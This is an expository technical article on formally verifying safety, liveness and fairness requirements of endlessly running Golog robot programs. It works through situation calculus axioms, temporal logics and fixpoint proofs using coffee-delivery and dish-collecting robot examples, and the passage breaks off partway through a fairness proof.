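# Verifying temporal properties of non-terminating Golog programs

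## Golog programs that run forever, and how they are modelled

Golog is a programming language for controlling robots and other agents. The programmer first specifies in formal logic which actions exist, when each is possible and what each changes. The program then combines these actions using constructs such as sequences and loops, and it may leave some choices open. *Golog* (Levesque, Reiter and colleagues, 1997) presented the language with a prototype interpreter and proposed it for the high-level control of robots and industrial processes, among other uses. *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, 2000) describes a concurrent version of Golog, designed for controllers that pursue a task while reacting to events around them. *High-level Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, 2024) places both languages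 midway between planning and programming, because the programmer sketches a plan and the interpreter searches for the missing details.

Many robot programs are meant to run forever. A robot that delivers coffee in an office, for example, serves one request and then looks for the next, and since another request can always arrive, its program is an infinite loop. Testing covers only a finite stretch of a few runs, while the requirements concern every run over its whole length: the robot must never do certain harmful things (safety), and it must always eventually do certain useful ones (liveness). Verification therefore aims to prove, before deployment, that all possible runs of the program meet these requirements. *Non-terminating processes in the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter, 2019), which had circulated as an unpublished manuscript since 1997, gave the first account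 of how to do this for Golog.

### Situations, fluents and axioms

The model underneath a Golog program is a theory in the situation calculus, a logic for changing worlds that goes back to John McCarthy. All change in it comes from named actions. A situation is the history of actions done so far. The constant S0 stands for the empty history, and do(a, s) stands for the history s with the action a added at the end. For example,

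```
do(load(d1, r1), do(requestDDR(d1, r1), S0))
```

is the history in which somebody first reports a dirty dish d1 in room r1 and a robot then loads it. One reads the actions from right to left. Situations form a tree with S0 at the root, and two different histories are always two different situations, even if they leave the world in the same state. An endless run therefore never comes back to an earlier situation.

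A fluent is a relation or function whose value actions can change. It takes a situation as its last argument. For example, DirtyDish(x, y, s) means that dirty dish x is in room y in situation s, and robotLocation(s) is the robot's location in s. For each action, a precondition axiom defines the predicate Poss(a, s), which holds when action a is possible in s.

Effects are harder to write down than preconditions. An axiom by which loading d1 removes it from r1 leaves open what happens to d2, to the other rooms and to everything else. To close the gap one would need frame axioms, which list what each action leaves alone. With A actions and F fluents their number is of the order of 2·A·F, so a domain with 100 actions and 50 fluents could need 10,000 of them. This is the frame problem. Raymond Reiter's answer was the successor state axiom, and Soutchanski (2025), in *Lecture 1*, derives such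 axioms step by step. The same derivation works for the dishes:

1. Collect the effects on the fluent. The action requestDDR(x, y), a request to remove dirty dish x from room y, makes DirtyDish(x, y) true. The action load(x, y) makes it false.
2. Assume that the list is complete. If DirtyDish(x, y) has just become true, the last action was requestDDR(x, y), and if it has just become false, the last action was load(x, y).
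3. Combine everything into one equivalence:

```
DirtyDish(x, y, do(a, s)) ≡
    a = requestDDR(x, y) ∨ (DirtyDish(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ load(x, y))
```

The variable a ranges over all actions, so this single axiom also covers every action that has nothing to do with dishes. The general pattern for a fluent F is

```
F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))
```

where γ⁺ collects the conditions under which an action makes F true and γ⁻ those under which an action makes it false. One such axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action give F + A axioms, which is 150 in the domain just mentioned. Unique names axioms come on top: different action names stand for different actions, and two load actions are the same only if they have the same arguments.

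A basic action theory, or action theory for short, consists of these axioms, axioms about the initial situation, and a few general axioms about the tree of situations. The initial axioms can be incomplete. For example, they may state that some dish in r1 is dirty without naming it, or leave the number of dishes unspecified. A property follows from the theory only if it holds in every world that satisfies the axioms, so a proof covers every initial state the axioms allow.

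The second step of the derivation relies on the modeller's assumption of completeness, which no later computation checks. If colleagues sometimes carry dishes away by hand and the theory has no action for that, a proof applies only to an office where it never happens. Soutchanski also notes that the basic form of Reiter's solution leaves out actions with uncertain outcomes, actions that take time, and indirect effects that nobody has written out.

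### Regression

Successor state axioms are also used for regression, which automatic verification relies on heavily. Regression rewrites a condition on the state after an action into an equivalent condition on the state before it. It substitutes the right-hand side of a fluent's successor state axiom wherever that fluent appears with the situation do(a, s).

Suppose one asks under what condition DirtyDish(x, y) holds after requestDDR(d1, r1). Substitution gives

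```
requestDDR(d1, r1) = requestDDR(x, y)
    ∨ (DirtyDish(x, y, s) ∧ requestDDR(d1, r1) ≠ load(x, y))
```

By the unique names axioms, the equation in the first line holds exactly when x = d1 and y = r1, and the inequality in the second line always holds. This leaves

```
(x = d1 ∧ y = r1) ∨ DirtyDish(x, y, s)
```

So after the request, the dirty dishes are d1 in r1 and any that were dirty before. For a longer history, one repeats the substitution, starting from the last action. If the robot loads d1 in r1 after the request, regressing through the load action gives DirtyDish(x, y) ∧ ¬(x = d1 ∧ y = r1). Regressing that formula through the request gives the same formula, because the request adds exactly the dish that the formula excludes.

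A theorem justifies this procedure by showing that a sentence about the state after a given sequence of actions follows from the whole action theory exactly when its regressed form follows from the theory's description of the initial situation, together with unique names for actions. Progression works in the opposite direction, updating a description of the current state to reflect the effects of an action. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) raises the possibility of using progression instead of regression to verify Golog programs. Regression alone is not enough for a program that never terminates, because there is no last action to start from.

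### Programs and their steps

Golog builds programs from actions and tests. The test φ? lets the program continue only if φ is true. A sequence δ1; δ2 runs one program after the other, and a choice δ1 | δ2 runs either of them. The pick operator, πx. δ, chooses some object and runs the rest of the program δ with that object in place of x. Iteration, δ*, runs δ any number of times, including zero. The familiar constructs are abbreviations:

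```
if φ then δ1 else δ2   =   (φ?; δ1) | (¬φ?; δ2)
while φ do δ           =   (φ?; δ)*; ¬φ?
loop δ                 =   while True do δ
```

ConGolog adds concurrency, written δ1 ‖ δ2, and models it as interleaving. Only one action happens at a time, and the actions of the two programs can be interleaved in any way that preserves the order within each program. If a, b and c are always possible, (a; b) ‖ c has three runs: a b c, a c b and c a b. A process is blocked while its next action is impossible or its next test fails, and it must wait for other processes to change the situation. In Lespérance's example, (a; P?; b) ‖ c, action a makes P false and c makes it true again, so the only run that completes is a c b. ConGolog also lets processes have different priorities, and it has interrupts, which start a piece of program whenever a trigger condition becomes true.

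The original definition of Golog gave these constructs a meaning through a relation Do(δ, s, s′), which holds when program δ, started in situation s, can end in situation s′. The rule for sequences shows the idea:

```
Do(δ1; δ2, s, s′)  =  ∃s″. Do(δ1, s, s″) ∧ Do(δ2, s″, s′)
```

For a sequence δ1; δ2, Do requires an intermediate situation s″ in which δ1 has finished. An endless loop never finishes, so Do(loop δ, s, s′) is false for every s′, and a loop that serves coffee has the same meaning as one that drives the robot down the stairs. A claim that φ holds after every complete execution is then true for any φ, even a contradiction, because there are no complete executions. Claßen and Lakemeyer (2008), in *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, point out that such claims are vacuously true and turn to properties that hold during a run.

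For that one needs a semantics of single steps. It describes a running program by its configuration: the program that remains to be run, together with the current situation. The predicate Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) holds when one step can lead from configuration (δ, s) to configuration (δ′, s′). The predicate Final(δ, s) holds when the program may legally stop there. Both follow the structure of the program:

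| Program | Possible single steps | May it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| a | if a is possible, do a; nothing remains | no |
| φ? | if φ is true, go on in the same situation; nothing remains | no |
| δ1; δ2 | a step of δ1, with δ2 still to come; or a step of δ2 if δ1 may stop | if both may |
| δ1 \| δ2 | a step of either program; the other one drops out | if either may |
| πx. δ | a step of δ with some object in place of x | if δ may, for some object |
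| δ* | a step of δ, with δ* still to come | yes |
| δ1 ‖ δ2 | a step of either program; the other stays as it is | if both may |

The relation Trans\* links a configuration to every configuration reachable from it by any number of such steps. The earlier relation Do is a special case, since Do(δ, s, s′) holds when Trans\* leads from (δ, s) to some (δ′, s′) that is Final. The loop has no reachable Final configuration, but all its intermediate configurations can still be examined. The graph of all reachable configurations and the steps between them is the program's transition system, and requirements on non-terminating programs are requirements on the paths through this graph. Axioms about Trans must quantify over remaining programs, so the theory has to treat programs as objects. Defining Trans\* also takes second-order logic, because first-order logic cannot define "reachable in any number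 of steps".

A configuration needs both the remaining program and the situation, because the situation alone may not determine what is left to do. After the action a, the program (a; b) | (a; c) has either b or c left, but the situation is do(a, S0) in either case. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), which still uses the ConGolog definitions, calls programs without this ambiguity "situation-determined".

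Authors differ on whether passing a test counts as a step, and a modeller has to know which convention a tool follows. In the table, it is a separate step, so another process can act between a test and the action after it. Suppose two robots share a queue that holds one request. Both find the queue non-empty, the faster one takes the request, and the slower one is blocked because it has nothing to select. ConGolog avoids this with special versions of if and while that make the test and the first action one unit. Claßen and Lakemeyer count only actions as steps and treat tests as conditions on the next action. They also write preconditions into the program by putting a test Poss(a)? before each action a.

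### The environment as a second process

Not every action belongs to the program. A request for coffee is an exogenous action: the environment does it. In ConGolog the modeller declares, with a predicate Exo, which actions can come from outside, and writes a small program for the environment that keeps choosing such actions:

```
δEXO  =  (πa. Exo(a)?; a)*
```

The system to verify is δ ‖ δEXO, the robot's program and the environment running concurrently. For endless runs, Claßen and Lakemeyer replace the star with a loop. The older account by De Giacomo and colleagues achieves the same result by adding a clause for Trans that lets any possible exogenous action extend the situation while the robot's program stays unchanged. Further axioms can then restrict when the environment acts.

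Interleaving sets no limit on how long one process may run while the other waits. The two example robots below differ on this point.

### A robot that delivers coffee

Claßen and Lakemeyer use a small version of the coffee robot, without locations. It has two fluents, HoldingCoffee and queue, and five actions, of which requestCoffee(p), a request by person p, is exogenous. The program is

```
loop:
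   if ¬Empty(queue)
   then πp. selectRequest(p); pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p)
   else wait
```

and the action theory is

```
Initially:     ¬HoldingCoffee(S0),  Empty(queue(S0))

Poss(wait, s)               ≡  True
Poss(requestCoffee(p), s)   ≡  ¬Full(queue(s))
Poss(selectRequest(p), s)   ≡  IsFirst(queue(s), p)
Poss(pickupCoffee, s)       ≡  ¬HoldingCoffee(s)
Poss(bringCoffee(p), s)     ≡  HoldingCoffee(s)

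HoldingCoffee(do(a, s)) ≡
      a = pickupCoffee
    ∨ (HoldingCoffee(s) ∧ ¬∃p. a = bringCoffee(p))

queue(do(a, s)) = q ≡
      ∃p. (a = requestCoffee(p) ∧ Enqueue(queue(s), p, q))
    ∨ ∃p. (a = selectRequest(p) ∧ Dequeue(queue(s), p, q))
    ∨ (q = queue(s) ∧ ¬∃p. (a = requestCoffee(p) ∨ a = selectRequest(p)))
```

The queue has a fixed number k of places and is a term list(p1, …, pk). A special name e fills the empty places. Enqueue puts a person in the first empty place. Dequeue removes the first person and moves the others up.

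For example, in S0 the queue is empty, so the robot can only wait, while the environment can issue a request. If Sue then asks for coffee, the situation becomes do(requestCoffee(Sue), S0) and the robot's program is unchanged. The action selectRequest(p) is now possible only for p = Sue, and after it the remaining program is pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(Sue), followed by the loop. After those two actions, the remaining program is the loop again, and the situation is four actions long. Further requests may arrive between any of these actions.

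Limiting the queue to k places keeps the model small and also prevents the environment from keeping the robot waiting forever. When the queue is full, no new request is possible until the robot selects someone. Since the queue preserves the order of arrival, every request eventually gets its turn. With an unlimited queue, the model would allow a run in which requests keep arriving forever and the robot never acts.

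The earlier version by De Giacomo and colleagues has a queue limit of 100 and adds movement:

```
proc DeliverCoffee
   loop:
      if Empty(queue) then True?
      else πp. selectRequest(p); ServeCoffee(p)

proc ServeCoffee(p)
   Goto(CM); pickupCoffee; Goto(office(p)); giveCoffee(p)

proc Goto(loc)
   startGo(robotLocation, loc); endGo(robotLocation, loc)
```

CM is the place of the coffee machine, where the robot stands at the start. Actions are instantaneous, so the model splits a journey into its start and its end, and requests can arrive while the robot is on its way. Picking up coffee now also requires the robot to be at CM, and giveCoffee(p), which takes the place of bringCoffee(p), requires it to be at p's office with coffee in hand. The new axioms for movement are

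```
Poss(startGo(l, l′), s) ≡
    ¬∃m, m′. going(m, m′, s) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ robotLocation(s) = l
Poss(endGo(l, l′), s) ≡ going(l, l′, s)

going(l, l′, do(a, s)) ≡
      (going(l, l′, s) ∧ a ≠ endGo(l, l′)) ∨ a = startGo(l, l′)
robotLocation(do(a, s)) = l ≡
      ∃m. a = endGo(m, l)
    ∨ (robotLocation(s) = l ∧ ¬∃m, m′. a = endGo(m, m′))
```

with no journey under way in S0. A fifth fluent, hasCoffee(p, s), becomes true when the robot gives p a cup and never becomes false again. A requirement that every request leads to coffee therefore has to refer to the robot's actions, since hasCoffee is already true for anyone whom the robot has served once.

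As printed, this program gets stuck on its first delivery. The robot starts at the coffee machine, so Goto(CM) needs to execute startGo(CM, CM), but startGo requires two different places. Requests fill the queue, and then no further action is possible. Making Goto do nothing when the robot is already at its destination fixes this. The error is in a much-cited example by three experts, and is of a kind that readers overlook but a systematic search of the program's runs finds.

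### A robot that collects dirty dishes

The second example comes from Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*. A robot starts in the kitchen, unloads what it carries, visits a room, loads the dirty dishes there and returns:

```
loop:
   while ∃x. OnRobot(x) do πx. unload(x);
   πy. ( goToRoom(y);
         while ∃x. DirtyDish(x, y) do πx. load(x, y) );
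   goToKitchen
```

People report dirty dishes at any time, so the environment is the program loop πx, y. requestDDR(x, y). The axiom for DirtyDish is the one derived above, and the other fluent has the axiom

```
OnRobot(x, do(a, s)) ≡
    ∃y. a = load(x, y) ∨ (OnRobot(x, s) ∧ a ≠ unload(x))
```

To keep the example short, the theory leaves out the robot's location and makes every action possible at all times. Claßen and colleagues also give a variant in which the pick operator chooses from a fixed list of dishes (d1 and d2) and rooms (r1 and r2). Every action in this variant is ground, meaning that all its arguments are fixed names, as in load(d1, r1).

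These simplifications suit a demonstration of an algorithm, but they affect the checking of liveness requirements on this model. Requests are always possible, so there is a run in which reports arrive forever and the robot never acts. "Every reported dish eventually leaves its room" fails on that run, whatever the robot's program is. The picks also allow unsuitable choices. With only d1 on board, the robot may choose unload(d2) repeatedly and never empty its tray, and in a room where only d1 is dirty it may load d2, which then counts as being on the robot. A test inside each pick, as in πx. (OnRobot(x)?; unload(x)), removes these runs. The fixed list can also keep the robot in r1 forever. If the initial axioms allow a third dirty dish there, the condition of the inner loop stays true whatever the robot does with d1 and d2.

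### Model checking, and why the state space is infinite

Model checking is an automatic method for verifying systems with finitely many states, such as circuits and communication protocols. Engineers supply the transition system and a requirement in a temporal logic, a notation for properties of whole runs, and the model checker computes which states satisfy the requirement. For example, to find out whether a system can reach a bad state, it starts from the set of bad states, adds every state from which one step leads into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Each round adds at least one state or ends the search, so a system with n states needs at most n rounds. If the final set contains the initial state, the requirement fails, and the path from there into the bad states is a concrete faulty run. Model checking can also handle endless runs, because in a finite graph every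 such run visits some state infinitely often. NuSMV and SPIN are well-known model checkers.

The transition systems of the two robots are infinite. Histories grow without limit, but that alone would be harmless, since one could merge all situations in which the fluents have the same values. Infinitely many states would still remain, for two reasons. First, the logic provides infinitely many names for objects, so infinitely many different people can be first in the coffee queue, and after selectRequest(p) the remaining program contains that person's name. Second, the initial axioms admit many worlds. In the dish example, any set of dishes, finite or infinite, may be dirty at the start, even if the picks are restricted to d1 and d2.

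A model checker could be used if a finite list of people were fixed in advance, but the answer would apply only to that list, and the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the queue. With ten employees and a limit of 100 requests, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different full queues. Claßen and Lakemeyer observe that most of the distinctions between states are unnecessary. For a queue with two places, they checked whether a run is possible in which the robot never selects a request. The names in the queue don't affect the answer, so three formulas cover every case: the queue is empty, it holds one request, or it is full. Each formula represents a set of states, infinite in the last two cases, and regression computes with the formulas directly.

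## Stating the requirement as a temporal formula

A formula such as Empty(queue) is true or false at one point of a run, but the requirements on a robot concern the whole run. A run that violates a safety requirement, such as "never more than five dishes on the tray", does so after finitely many steps. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness requirement, such as "every dirty dish eventually leaves its room", because the robot may still collect the dish later. Fairness means that whatever keeps waiting for a turn eventually gets one. It can be a requirement on the robot (every request for coffee gets its turn) or an assumption about the system (the robot's program gets its turn alongside the environment).

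### Operators on runs

Temporal logics express such requirements with four operators:

| Operator | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds after the next action |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every point before that |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later point |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later point |

F φ abbreviates True U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. The two operators are often combined. GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and FG φ means that φ holds forever from some point on.

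The word "now" in the table matters because G covers the initial situation as well as later ones. Claßen and colleagues asked whether the dish robot has a run on which a dish stays dirty forever, and wrote this as G DirtyDish(x, y). They found that such a run exists only for a dish that is dirty at the start. A dish reported an hour later can also stay dirty forever if the robot never visits its room, but G DirtyDish(x, y) is false on that run because the dish was not dirty at the start. FG DirtyDish(x, y) is true in both cases.

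A program usually has many runs, so a requirement also needs a path quantifier: A for "on all runs" and E for "on some run". Each is definable from the other, since A φ is ¬E¬φ. Three standard logics differ in how they combine path quantifiers with the operators:

- In LTL (linear temporal logic) a formula describes a single run, and the program satisfies it if all runs do.
- In CTL (computation tree logic) every temporal operator comes directly after an A or an E. For example, AG EF InKitchen means that from every reachable point the robot can still get back to the kitchen, which LTL cannot express. CTL in turn cannot express A(GF φ ⊃ GF ψ), the usual form of a requirement under a fairness assumption.
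- CTL\* permits any mixture and contains the other two.

These logics are normally built from atomic propositions, but a Golog programmer needs first-order formulas. *On the Decidability of Verifying LTL Properties of Golog Programs* (Zarrieß and Claßen, 2014) replaces the propositions with first-order sentences. It uses CTL\* over the logic C2, which has two variables and counting quantifiers. The limit on the tray is then AG ∃≤5x. OnRobot(x), where ∃≤5x means "for at most five x".

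### Four fixpoint patterns

De Giacomo and colleagues used no temporal operators. They defined each property as a set of configurations, directly in second-order logic. Write ⟨−⟩P if some step leads to a configuration in the set P, and [−]P if every possible step does:

```
⟨−⟩P  =  ∃δ′, s′. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) ∧ P(δ′, s′)
[−]P  =  ∀δ′, s′. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) ⊃ P(δ′, s′)
```

Some run from a configuration reaches ψ if ψ already holds there, or if one step leads to a configuration from which some run reaches ψ. The set P of such configurations therefore satisfies the equation P ≡ ψ ∨ ⟨−⟩P. A solution of such an equation is called a fixpoint, and there can be several. For example, if a program has a single endless run on which ψ never holds, the empty set solves the equation, but so does the set of all configurations on the run, because each has a successor in the set. Only the empty set is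 correct, so "eventually" requires the least fixpoint, written μ. "Always" requires the greatest fixpoint, written ν, which contains every configuration that its equation does not rule out. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that both fixpoints exist if P occurs only under an even number of negations.

Four patterns cover the basic requirements:

| Fixpoint formula | Meaning | With operators |
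|---|---|---|
| μP. ψ ∨ ⟨−⟩P | some run reaches ψ | EF ψ |
| μP. ψ ∨ (⟨−⟩True ∧ [−]P) | every run reaches ψ | AF ψ |
| νP. ψ ∧ ⟨−⟩P | ψ holds throughout some endless run | EG ψ |
| νP. ψ ∧ [−]P | ψ holds throughout every run | AG ψ |

The conjunct ⟨−⟩True in the pattern for AF means that at least one step is possible. A blocked configuration has no steps, so [−]P is trivially true there. Without the conjunct, a robot stuck in a corridor would count as eventually delivering.

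Since ψ may refer to the remaining program as well as the situation, the patterns also cover termination. If ψ is φ(s) ∧ Final(δ), the EF pattern means that some execution terminates with φ true. If ψ is ¬Final(δ) ∧ ⟨−⟩True, the AG pattern means that no run ever stops or gets stuck, which is a sensible first check for any robot program that should run forever. The coffee program with movement, as printed, fails this check because it gets stuck on its first delivery.

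For the coffee robot, De Giacomo and colleagues expressed "every request is eventually served" and "possibly no request is ever served" with formulas equivalent to these:

```
EventuallyServed(p, δ, s):
    μP. (∃s″. s = do(selectRequest(p), s″)) ∨ (⟨−⟩True ∧ [−]P)

Fair(δ0, s0):
    ∀p, δ, s, s′. s = do(requestCoffee(p), s′) ∧ Trans*(δ0, s0, δ, s)
                  ⊃ EventuallyServed(p, δ, s)

PossiblyAlwaysIdle(δ0, s0):
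    νP. (∀p, s″. s ≠ do(selectRequest(p), s″)) ∧ ⟨−⟩P
```

Fair requires that, from every reachable configuration in which the last action was a request by some person p, all runs reach a situation in which the robot has just selected p. PossiblyAlwaysIdle requires at least one endless run in which the robot never selects anyone. Once Goto is repaired, the coffee robot satisfies both formulas, which is possible because nobody asks for coffee on the idle run.

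### Temporal operators for a named program

The logic ESG, which Claßen and Lakemeyer designed for this purpose, makes such requirements much shorter. The formula δφ means that φ holds on all runs of program δ, and ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩φ means that it holds on some run. Inside φ one can use the four temporal operators, first-order quantifiers, and Occ(t), which is true if t was the last action. If δ is the coffee program running concurrently with its environment, the two requirements are

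```
[[δ]] G (Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F Occ(selectRequest(p)))
⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G ¬∃p. Occ(selectRequest(p))
```

The free variable p stands for any person. The first formula requires only that the robot select p. To require a delivery, one would have to replace selectRequest with bringCoffee. The formula also doesn't require a separate selection for each request. If Sue asks twice before her turn, selecting her once satisfies the formula for both requests, so a program that deletes duplicates from the queue would pass.

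An ESG path quantifier names its program, so one formula can compare two programs. The quantifier also starts its program from the beginning. Suppose we replace the bare F with δF, adding a second δ to imitate the nested quantifiers of CTL. If Sue asks while the robot is carrying Bill's coffee, the inner δ describes a robot that restarts its loop at that moment, selects the next request and then cannot pick up a cup because its hand is full. The path quantifiers of Zarrieß and Claßen instead continue with whatever remains of the program. ESG also has A and E, but they range over arbitrary action sequences, so AG φ is a much stronger requirement in ESG than in CTL\* over the runs of one program. A formula copied from one paper to another can therefore change meaning.

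### May a variable keep its value across time?

What separates these languages most is whether a quantifier may stand outside a temporal operator and bind a variable inside it. For the dish robot, compare

```
∃x, y. ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G DirtyDish(x, y)
⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G ∃x, y. DirtyDish(x, y)
```

In the first formula, x and y keep their values along the run, so the formula means that one particular dish stays dirty in one particular room forever. The second means only that at every moment some dish is dirty somewhere. It can be true even if the robot collects every dish, provided new ones keep appearing.

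"Each person who asks is served" needs a variable that keeps its value over time, because the person the robot selects must be the one who asked. The fixpoint formulas and ESG both allow such a variable. Zarrieß and Claßen (2016), in *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, do not allow temporal operators inside the scope of object quantifiers, a restriction they describe as common. Only sentences without free variables can then appear under a temporal operator, which makes it possible to treat each sentence as a single proposition once a finite abstraction exists.

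To see what is lost, add a fluent Waiting(p) to the coffee example. The action requestCoffee(p) makes it true and selectRequest(p) makes it false. With closed sentences one can write

```
A GF ¬Waiting(Sue)
AG (∃p. Waiting(p) ⊃ F HoldingCoffee)
A GF ¬∃p. Waiting(p)
```

The first formula is the right requirement, but only for Sue. The second is too weak, since a robot that fetches coffee only for Bill can satisfy it while Sue waits forever. The third means that again and again nobody is waiting, which is too strong because new requests can keep a queue with two or more places from ever being empty, even though everyone gets a turn.

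The practical loss is often smaller than this suggests. Zarrieß and Claßen consider programs in which every action is ground, so only people on a fixed list can ask for coffee, and one can write the first formula once for each of them. The loss remains for objects that the initial axioms leave unnamed. For example, if a third dirty dish is in r1 from the start and the theory has no name for it, one cannot write a separate formula for that dish.

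The first-order μ-calculus takes a middle position. It has the same μ and ν, and ⟨−⟩ and [−] refer to the possible next actions. In the version of *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015), a variable may keep its value from one situation to the next only while LIVE(x) holds, which means that x currently belongs to the extension of some fluent. The requirement that nobody waits forever becomes

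```
νX. (∀x. LIVE(x) ∧ Waiting(x) ⊃
         μY. ¬Waiting(x) ∨ (LIVE(x) ∧ ⟨−⟩True ∧ [−]Y))
    ∧ [−]X
```

The restriction does not affect this requirement, because a person is live as long as Waiting holds of them. It would affect a requirement about a customer who leaves, no longer appears in any fluent, and returns a week later.

In *First-order mu-calculus over Generic Transition Systems and Applications to the Situation Calculus* (2018), Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues compared this version with two more liberal ones, including one with unrestricted quantification across states. They found that all three have the same expressive power over generic transition systems, in which objects matter only through the relations they stand in. The fixpoint language of De Giacomo and colleagues corresponds to the unrestricted version.

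None of the three covers first-order LTL, although the propositional μ-calculus covers propositional LTL. Calvanese and colleagues point out that this follows from a difference in decidability. If every state contains a bounded number of objects, verification is decidable for the first-order μ-calculus but undecidable for first-order LTL. In first-order LTL, one can fix a run first and then quantify over objects along it, as in "there is a run on which everybody gets coffee". In the μ-calculus, one quantifies over objects at a state and then over runs from there, so different people may get their coffee on different runs. This makes no difference to the coffee robot's fairness requirement, which concerns all runs.

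### Runs that stop, and requirements that hold vacuously

Some Golog runs end, either because the program has finished or because it is blocked. Claßen and Lakemeyer count finished and endless runs as runs of δ, but not blocked ones. Claßen and colleagues count only endless runs. Under either definition, if every run of a program ends up blocked, δφ is true for any φ.

The faulty coffee program shows how misleading this can be. In the version with movement, where we let the robot execute wait when the queue is empty, the program blocks as soon as the robot selects somebody. Requests then fill the queue, and nothing further can happen. The only infinite run is the one on which nobody ever requests coffee and the robot waits forever. "Every request is eventually served" is true on that run, so in ESG a robot that never delivers a cup meets the requirement. The fixpoint formula Fair is false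 for the same program because of the conjunct ⟨−⟩True.

Zarrieß and Claßen remove the problem by making every run endless. They add two fluents, Term and Fail, and two artificial actions. Where the program may stop, the first action makes Term true and can repeat forever. Where the program may not stop and no step is possible, the second action does the same with Fail. Temporal formulas then apply to blocked runs too, and AG ¬Fail requires that the system never gets stuck.

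This check covers the whole system. If the dish robot's program is blocked, people can still report dishes, so a next step always exists and Fail never becomes true. To detect a blocked robot, one can add a fluent RobotActed that the robot's actions make true and requests make false. The requirement is then AG EF RobotActed, which means that from every reachable point, the robot can still act at some time.

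A requirement of the form "whenever φ, eventually ψ" also holds vacuously if φ never occurs. The 2016 paper by Zarrieß and Claßen contains an example that looks harmless. A program moves a virtual machine vm between two servers, s1 and s2. Attacks can overload a server, and repairs restore it. The requirement is that all processes on vm can be available infinitely often even if both servers are overloaded infinitely often:

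```
A GF (Ovl(s1) ∧ Ovl(s2))  ⊃  E GF ∀x. (Runs(vm, x) ⊃ Avail(x))
```

The environment can repair s1 forever, and on that run s1 is never overloaded again. The left-hand side concerns all runs, so this run makes it false, and the implication is then true whatever the program does. The formula expresses the intended meaning only if both conditions apply to the same run, as in E(GF φ ∧ GF ψ).

An easy safeguard is to check that the trigger φ of each such requirement can occur, that is, that EF φ holds. This check fails for the faulty coffee robot in ESG because the only run that counts contains no request. The action theory also needs a consistency check, because if its axioms contradict each other, no world satisfies them and every requirement follows.

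### When the environment never pauses

On the run that repeats requestDDR(d1, r1) forever, the dish robot never gets a turn and d1 stays in r1. This run is a counterexample to "every reported dish eventually leaves its room", but we learn nothing about the robot from it, because no program could prevent it.

The coffee robot's limited queue rules out such starvation. Suppose the queue has two places. The robot has just selected Ann, Bill is in the queue, and Sue's request takes the last place. The environment now has no possible action, so the robot must pick up a cup, bring it to Ann and select Bill. Selecting Bill frees one place, which one new request can fill. The robot then has to serve Bill and select Sue. Counting the new request, the robot selects Sue at the seventh action after her request, which is the longest possible wait with two places.

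A modeller can give the dish robot similar protection by making requestDDR(x, y) possible only if DirtyDish(x, y) is false. With two dishes and two rooms, at most four reports can then arrive in a row before the robot must act. This limit depends on the fixed list. If infinitely many different dishes can appear, the environment can keep reporting new ones forever.

The alternative is to leave the model alone and put the assumption into the requirement:

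```
A (GF RobotActed  ⊃  GF ¬DirtyDish(d1, r1))
```

This requirement concerns only runs on which the robot acts infinitely often. CTL cannot express it, so it needs LTL, CTL\* or nested fixpoints. The dish robot still fails, but now because its program may pick r2 on every round and never visit r1, which the programmer can address.

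## Proving a property by hand or with a theorem prover

De Giacomo and colleagues express the action theory, the meaning of the program and the requirement as formulas of second-order logic. Verifying the coffee robot then means deriving the requirement, such as Fair(DeliverCoffee, S0), from the other formulas by ordinary logical reasoning. This can work even when the initial axioms are incomplete, there are infinitely many people, and requests may arrive at any moment. In 1997 there was little alternative, because automatic techniques existed only for worlds with a finite list of objects known in advance.

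### Induction and coinduction

Requirements on endless runs are least or greatest fixpoints, and each kind has its own proof principle. Let Z be the fixpoint and Φ(P, x) the right-hand side of its equation, for example ψ ∨ ⟨−⟩P. The following holds for every set P:

```
Induction, for a least fixpoint Z:
    if Φ(P, y) ⊃ P(y) for all y, then Z(x) ⊃ P(x) for all x

Coinduction, for a greatest fixpoint Z:
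    if P(y) ⊃ Φ(P, y) for all y, then P(x) ⊃ Z(x) for all x
```

Induction can show that everything in Z has some property P. For example, the reachable configurations are the smallest set that contains the starting configuration and every configuration that can be reached in one step from a member. If the starting configuration has P, and every step from a configuration with P leads to another with P, then every reachable configuration has P. Such a property is called an invariant.

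To show by coinduction that a configuration belongs to Z, one has to find a suitable set P that contains it. For example, the claim that the coffee robot may stay idle forever is written νP. (nobody was just selected) ∧ ⟨−⟩P. While the queue is empty, the program tests its loop condition, finds no request and skips. None of these steps adds an action, so the situation remains S0. Let P contain the configurations that the loop passes through during these steps. In each of them, nobody was just selected and one possible step leads to another member of P, which proves the claim.

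Showing that a configuration belongs to a least fixpoint requires a different argument. The least fixpoint is the intersection of all sets P that satisfy the condition in the induction principle, so one shows that the configuration is in an arbitrary P of this kind.

### Why every coffee request is served

De Giacomo and colleagues state that the coffee robot is fair but do not print a proof. One can be given in four steps, once Goto has been repaired:

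```
proc Goto(loc)
   if robotLocation = loc then True?
   else startGo(robotLocation, loc); endGo(robotLocation, loc)
```

1. The robot never gets stuck. This needs an invariant that lists, for each point of the program, the facts that hold there. Before pickupCoffee, for instance, the robot is at the coffee machine with nothing in its hand. Requests change only the queue and cannot make it empty, so they leave these facts intact, and the robot's next step is always possible. With the program as printed, the proof breaks down here, at startGo(CM, CM).

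2. While person p waits, let n be p's place in the queue (the first one, if p has asked more than once) and f the number of free places. Let r be the largest number of steps the robot may need up to and including its next selection. Tests count as steps, so r is at most 11: three for each of two journeys, two for picking up and giving the coffee, two for the tests at the top of the loop and one for the selection. Now define

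```
m = 12(n − 1) + r + f
```

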